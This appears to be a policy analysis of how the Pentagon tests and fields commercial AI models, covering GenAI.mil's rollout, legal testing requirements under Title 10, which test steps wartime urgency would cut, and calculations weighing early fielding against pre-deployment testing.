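The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said that ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon follow. By 9 February, DefenseScoop was reporting that ChatGPT would be added. On 2 July the Pentagon was still planning to add models, according to Kelley (2026), *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August, 265 days after the launch.

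Claude is absent because of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Vincent reports that Anthropic wanted contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon then named Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove the company's products from national security systems. In late August a federal judge ruled the designation illegal.

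There seems to be no public explanation of why ChatGPT and Grok took so long. Security approval very likely caused part of the wait. Both models cleared Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest authorization for sensitive but unclassified data, and Tucker's article on the launch mentions "months of security testing". Contract talks may also have taken time. The Department of War's January strategy gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services, and the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over that issue.

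The strategy's 30-day target is not a fair benchmark for the 265 days, because it applies to deploying a vendor's newest model, while OpenAI and xAI were joining the platform for the first time. Now that both have contracts and approvals, their next models could arrive much faster. But each vendor still faces more approvals, because the strategy calls for GenAI.mil to offer models at every classification level.

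The wait was also long enough for performance tests. In 265 days, one expert working full time could have scored about 18,000 summaries at five minutes each. Testers would have needed a copy of the model on a test network, which an authorizing official can approve for testing only. There is no public account of whether anyone ran such tests.

### Fitting the tests into 30 days

Suppose the headquarters wants evidence that the summariser succeeds at least 99% of the time in each of 12 conditions, such as quiet nights, busy nights and nights when reports conflict. (The figures are illustrative.) At 299 runs per condition, it needs 3,588 runs. One expert scoring each summary in five minutes needs 299 hours, or more than seven working weeks. Three experts sharing the work finish in twelve and a half working days. If the headquarters wants three opinions on every summary, it needs nine experts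 to finish in the same time.

The schedule below starts on a Monday, just after the vendor releases the model. It assumes the headquarters already has an approved network and a contract with the vendor.

| Days | Steps that have to follow one another | Work in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Write the cases and the test plan, book experts and crews | Keep the network's security approval up to date |
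| 1–5 | Vendor installs the model on the secret network and security staff check it | Testers try invented reports on the vendor's own servers |
| 8 | Software makes all 3,588 runs | Red team starts work on a second copy |
| 9–25 | Three experts score the summaries | Red team continues, operator trial starts on day 15 |
| 26 | Analysts combine the results | Operator trial ends |
| 29–30 | Official reads the evidence and decides | |

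Hiring more experts would shorten the scoring, but not much else. The model can't read secret reports until it is on the secret network, and the experts can't start scoring until it has produced summaries. The operator trial starts a week after the runs because the best errors to plant are ones the model actually made, and the experts need a few days to find some. Ten working days are enough for the trial if five crews each work ten shifts, with errors planted in one of every 20 summaries. A headquarters with a single crew would have to plant errors in about a quarter of the summaries to finish in the same time.

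For programs on the oversight list, the test plan can also delay testing. Under DoD's instruction on operational testing, testers must submit the plan at least 30 days before the test starts, unless everyone involved agrees on a different timetable. If they submitted it on the day a model was released, testing could not begin for 30 days. To avoid that wait, they would have to write and submit a general plan in advance that suits any new model.

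The schedule leaves no time for retesting. If the experts find a serious fault on day 20 and the vendor corrects it, repeating all the scoring takes another twelve and a half working days.

Even a very good model will probably bring some bad news. If the summariser truly succeeds 99.9% of the time in every condition, its chance of getting through all the runs without a failure is

$$0.999^{3588} \approx 0.03$$

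On average, about three of the 12 conditions would contain at least one failure. If testers decide beforehand to allow one failure per condition, the chance of passing all 12 rises to 36%, but each condition then needs 473 runs and the scoring takes 473 hours. A sensible official would therefore plan to judge each condition separately, and could approve the summariser on day 30 for the conditions it passed while keeping it switched off in the others as testing continued.

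### Which operational tests the law protects

Three sections of Title 10, the part of federal law that governs the armed forces, protect operational and live fire testing. Congress wrote them for systems like the radar, and they mostly don't cover a rented language model.

Section 139 of the U.S. Code, *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, makes the head of the operational test office independent of the officials who buy weapons. It defines operational testing as a field test of "any item of (or key component of) weapons, equipment, or munitions" under realistic combat conditions. A lawyer could argue that a model inside a targeting system is a key component of a weapon, but it would be harder to argue this for a model that summarises reports.

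Section 139 also requires the director to tell Congress each year about waivers of test requirements. The report is due by 31 January and covers the fiscal year that ended the previous September. Congress might therefore not read about a waiver granted in October 2026 until January 2028.

Section 4171 of the U.S. Code, *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, sets the main testing requirement. A major weapon system can't go beyond low-rate initial production until it has completed its first operational test, and a computer simulation alone doesn't count. Under the Code, low-rate production supplies the first units for testing and lets factories increase output in an orderly way. A rented AI model has no such stage because the vendor can serve ten users or a million with the same model, so there is no production decision for the law to delay.

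Even for weapons, section 4171 limits production more than use. The U.S. Code allows the military to put a system into operational use before the final production decision, but the director must then report on the testing as soon as practicable. An army at war could therefore send its first few radars to the front before their test was complete.

Section 4172 requires live fire tests of vehicles, weapons and munitions, so it covers a language model only if the Secretary of Defense designates the system that contains it. It is the only one of the three sections with a wartime exception. The U.S. Code lets the President suspend any of its provisions "in time of war or mobilization".

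Congress loosened the rules for new software in December 2025. Section 218 of the fiscal 2026 defence authorization act requires the Pentagon to create an alternative test pathway. Programs on it can skip the master test plan and the initial operational test if they have a single test strategy and a data collection strategy. The director can see all their raw data and still evaluates it, but can't require them to get a test plan approved before they start.

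The pathway is for programs that the Secretary designates and for those "relating to software and covered hardware" that began on or after 18 December 2025. It isn't clear whether the quoted phrase covers software by itself. War on the Rocks interprets the section as making certain software programs eligible for the pathway without guaranteeing them access. If Agent Network counts as an acquisition program at all, it is probably new enough to qualify.

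Congress may change these rules again. Bill Sponsor lists a section in the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 on "improving" the alternative pathway, and proposals from the House Armed Services Committee include an "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework".

Pentagon policy goes a little further than the law. Under DoD's instruction, a service needs an operational test if it will supply capabilities that affect how well troops can fight, which could well include the summariser. But the instruction requires testers of services to focus mainly on cyber security and on whether the service works with other systems, so they could follow it without checking whether a summary left out a column. Because the requirement is policy, the Pentagon can waive it without asking Congress.

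The director could still choose to supervise an important AI program, but his office has few people to do it. It had 45 positions in September 2025, compared with 126 authorised civilian posts before the cuts. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the office's oversight list included only 15 of about 110 programs on the Pentagon's fast-track route for prototypes and early fielding. The office's staff told GAO that the services might use such routes to avoid tests the law requires. GAO did not identify any faulty system that had reached troops this way.

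### Which steps officials would cut

An official in a hurry is more likely to cut a step if it is slow, if somebody can waive it without Congress, or if nobody would notice its absence at first. The table applies these criteria to a rented summariser, with the steps most at risk at the top.

| Step | Slow? | Waivable without Congress? | Absence unnoticed at first? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
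| Operator trial | Yes | Yes | Yes | Dropped |
| Retest after each update | Yes, if updates are frequent | Yes | Yes | Dropped for small updates |
| Expert scoring | Yes | Yes | Yes | Shortened |
| Writing new test cases | Yes | Yes | Yes | Shortened |
| Red-teaming | Depends on its scope | Mostly | Yes, until an enemy attacks | Shortened |
| Security approval | Yes | Partly, an official can accept more risk | No | Shortened |
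| Site accreditation | Yes | Partly | No | Shortened |

The top four rows have the same answers, so those answers can't show which of the four steps a war would cut first. Officials are more likely to shorten a step if a quicker version still produces a useful result. Cutting the scoring from 299 runs per condition to 29 reduces the work in the 12-condition example from 299 hours to 29. The result then supports a success rate of 90% instead of 99%, which is a big loss, but it still rules out a bad system. Testers can also reuse old cases or rely on the vendor's results instead of writing new cases.

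Small operator trials are much less useful. With 16 crews, the trial described earlier could measure the summariser's benefit to within ten percentage points. With two crews, the margin is about 28 points, too wide to tell a very helpful system from a harmful one. The trial would also take experienced officers away from their work, and in a war their headquarters would want them back. Officials would probably skip the trial and ask users for feedback instead.

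Retesting could be cut for a different reason. No single retest takes very long, but a headquarters that has already accepted the summariser can easily treat the next update as too minor to retest. After five such updates, it may be running a very different system from the one it tested.

This ranking is a prediction, and nobody has published a list of dropped tests to check it against. The Pentagon's actions so far mostly fit it. According to MeriTalk's *Army Overhauls Software Acquisition to Speed Delivery*, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll wrote in a July 2026 memo that testing and security should "enable, not impede, rapid delivery". He told test organisations to automate, test during development, and accept vendors' data when feasible. He also ordered the Army's security staff to use continuous authorization and accept approvals from elsewhere in the Army. These measures all shorten a step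 but keep some form of it.

Security approval has been cut least. According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon's September instruction on AI-assisted programming allows teams to use AI tools on proprietary software only after formal security approval. It also requires a person to review any AI-written change to code that affects safety or security. The GenAI.mil case also suggests this, since the wait for ChatGPT lasted nearly nine months even though Hegseth had named security approvals among the "blockers" to eliminate.

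A war may delay some tests rather than cut them. DoD's instruction already lets the services field a system quickly for urgent needs and schedule an assessment after deployment. That is reasonable if the assessment takes place. But once officers depend on the summariser every morning, a commander will be reluctant to switch it off even if a late test goes badly, and testers will struggle to find a crew that still works without it.

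### Operation Epic Fury

The 2026 campaign against Iran is the best-known case of a general-purpose model in combat, but it provides very little evidence about testing. Claude and Maven reportedly produced roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. War on the Rocks cites Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes over the whole 38-day campaign, an average of about 340 a day, and says Project Maven claims to have since reached 5,000 targets in a single day.

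These figures measure quantity. Public accounts don't explain how the work was divided among Claude, Maven's image-recognition models and the staff. If officers had already found most of the targets and Claude prioritised them, its mistakes would have had different consequences than if it had proposed the targets itself.

No public record seems to show what tests Claude had passed before the campaign. The 2024 results for Maven cover only image recognition. The Pentagon may have run thorough tests in secret, or it may have relied on Anthropic's own results and on Maven's long service with other software.

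The number of strikes isn't enough to calculate an error rate. The first day's total would be 1,000 targets whether 1% or 10% of them were wrong. To estimate the rate, someone would have to examine a random sample of the targets afterwards and decide what had really been there.

The count of 1,000 targets in a day doesn't show that people failed to check them either, because several officers can work at once. That rate is one target every 86 seconds. If each target took one officer ten minutes, seven officers on duty at all times could have reviewed them all. At 5,000 targets a day, the command would need 35 officers on duty.

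War on the Rocks says that the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Tempo also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available, how strong the air defences are, and how much work staff did on targeting before the war. None of the public figures separates the effect of AI from the effect of two decades of other changes.

If the Pentagon removed Claude from Maven, as it ordered staff to do, a different model now does that work or will soon. Whatever Central Command learned about Claude's mistakes would be a poor guide to the new model's mistakes.

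### When fielding early saves lives

Testers usually consider the harm a faulty system might do, but seldom the harm from delaying a good one. Hegseth took the opposite view in a November 2025 speech quoted by Military Times: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". He is sometimes right, and a simple calculation shows when.

Suppose a headquarters needs to notice 50 important enemy movements a day. Its officers miss three of them when they work alone and two when they use the summariser. Delaying the summariser for a 30-day test would therefore mean 30 more missed movements, some of which could be columns that reach a brigade without warning.

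Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the summariser has a fault that the test would find. With the fault, the headquarters misses six movements a day instead of two. Testing first is the better choice if

$$q\,h\,T > b\,D$$

where $q$ is the chance of the fault, $h$ is the number of extra misses it causes each day, $T$ is the number of days before users notice and correct it, $b$ is the daily benefit of a sound summariser, and $D$ is the length of the test in days. Here the left side is $0.2 \times 4 \times T$ and the right side is $1 \times 30$, so testing first is better only if the fault would last more than 37.5 days in service.

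Many faults would not last nearly that long. If the summariser cut off its longer pages halfway down, officers would notice on the first morning. Fielding it untested would lead, on average, to less than one extra missed movement, compared with 30 from waiting. In such cases Hegseth's plan to put systems in operators' hands and correct them within days is clearly better than a month of tests.

Large numbers of users also find visible faults that are too rare for testers to see. If GenAI.mil's two million weekly users each ask one question a day, a fault that affects one answer in a million will appear about twice a day, but no test agency could do enough runs to find it.

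### Faults that officers don't notice

Suppose officers eventually learn from other sources about 2% of the movements the summariser leaves out. They would discover a missed movement about every 25 days with a sound summariser and about every eight with the faulty one. Because even a sound summariser misses some movements, they might reasonably wait for five discoveries before they blamed it. With the faulty one, that would take about 42 days on average, slightly longer than the break-even point of 37.5 days. If they learned of only 1%, it would take 83 days, and testing first would have prevented about 37 misses on average.

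Faults of this kind can be common. War on the Rocks cites HalluLens, a benchmark in which leading models made up answers about nonexistent things up to 94% of the time. The questions are designed to cause such errors, and the newest models may do better. Still, an officer who asks about a brigade that doesn't exist and gets a confident answer won't see a fault to report.

Expert scoring and operator trials are the steps that deal with varying outputs, and both would be among the first steps a war would cut.

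A headquarters that can't wait could check summaries in service and recover much of what it loses. Suppose it produces 20 summaries a day and an expert checks five at random, which takes 25 minutes. If the movements are spread evenly among the summaries, he sees about a quarter of the omissions. In a week he would expect to find three or four omissions with a sound summariser and ten or eleven with the faulty one. In this example, a fault that lasts a week causes fewer than six extra misses on average, so fielding early with a daily check is better than waiting 30 days or fielding with no check.

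The calculation assumes that missed movements are much alike and that the headquarters can recover from a few. That may be reasonable for a summariser backed up by other sources. But if an agent proposes targets, a single unnoticed error can kill people the first time it occurs, and finding it a week later would be too late to prevent those deaths.

Testing before fielding is also worse at finding rare faults than its supporters may assume. If a fault appears at random in one summary out of 1,000, a test of 299 runs has only a 26% chance of showing it. At 20 summaries a day, the fault would appear in field use about once every 50 days, so field use is also unlikely to reveal it within a month.

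Testers have a much bigger advantage when a fault is rare only because the conditions that cause it are rare. The 30-passage limit in the assurance-case example does no harm on quiet nights, so months of successful use would give officers no warning, but testers can load 3,000 reports in an afternoon and see what happens.
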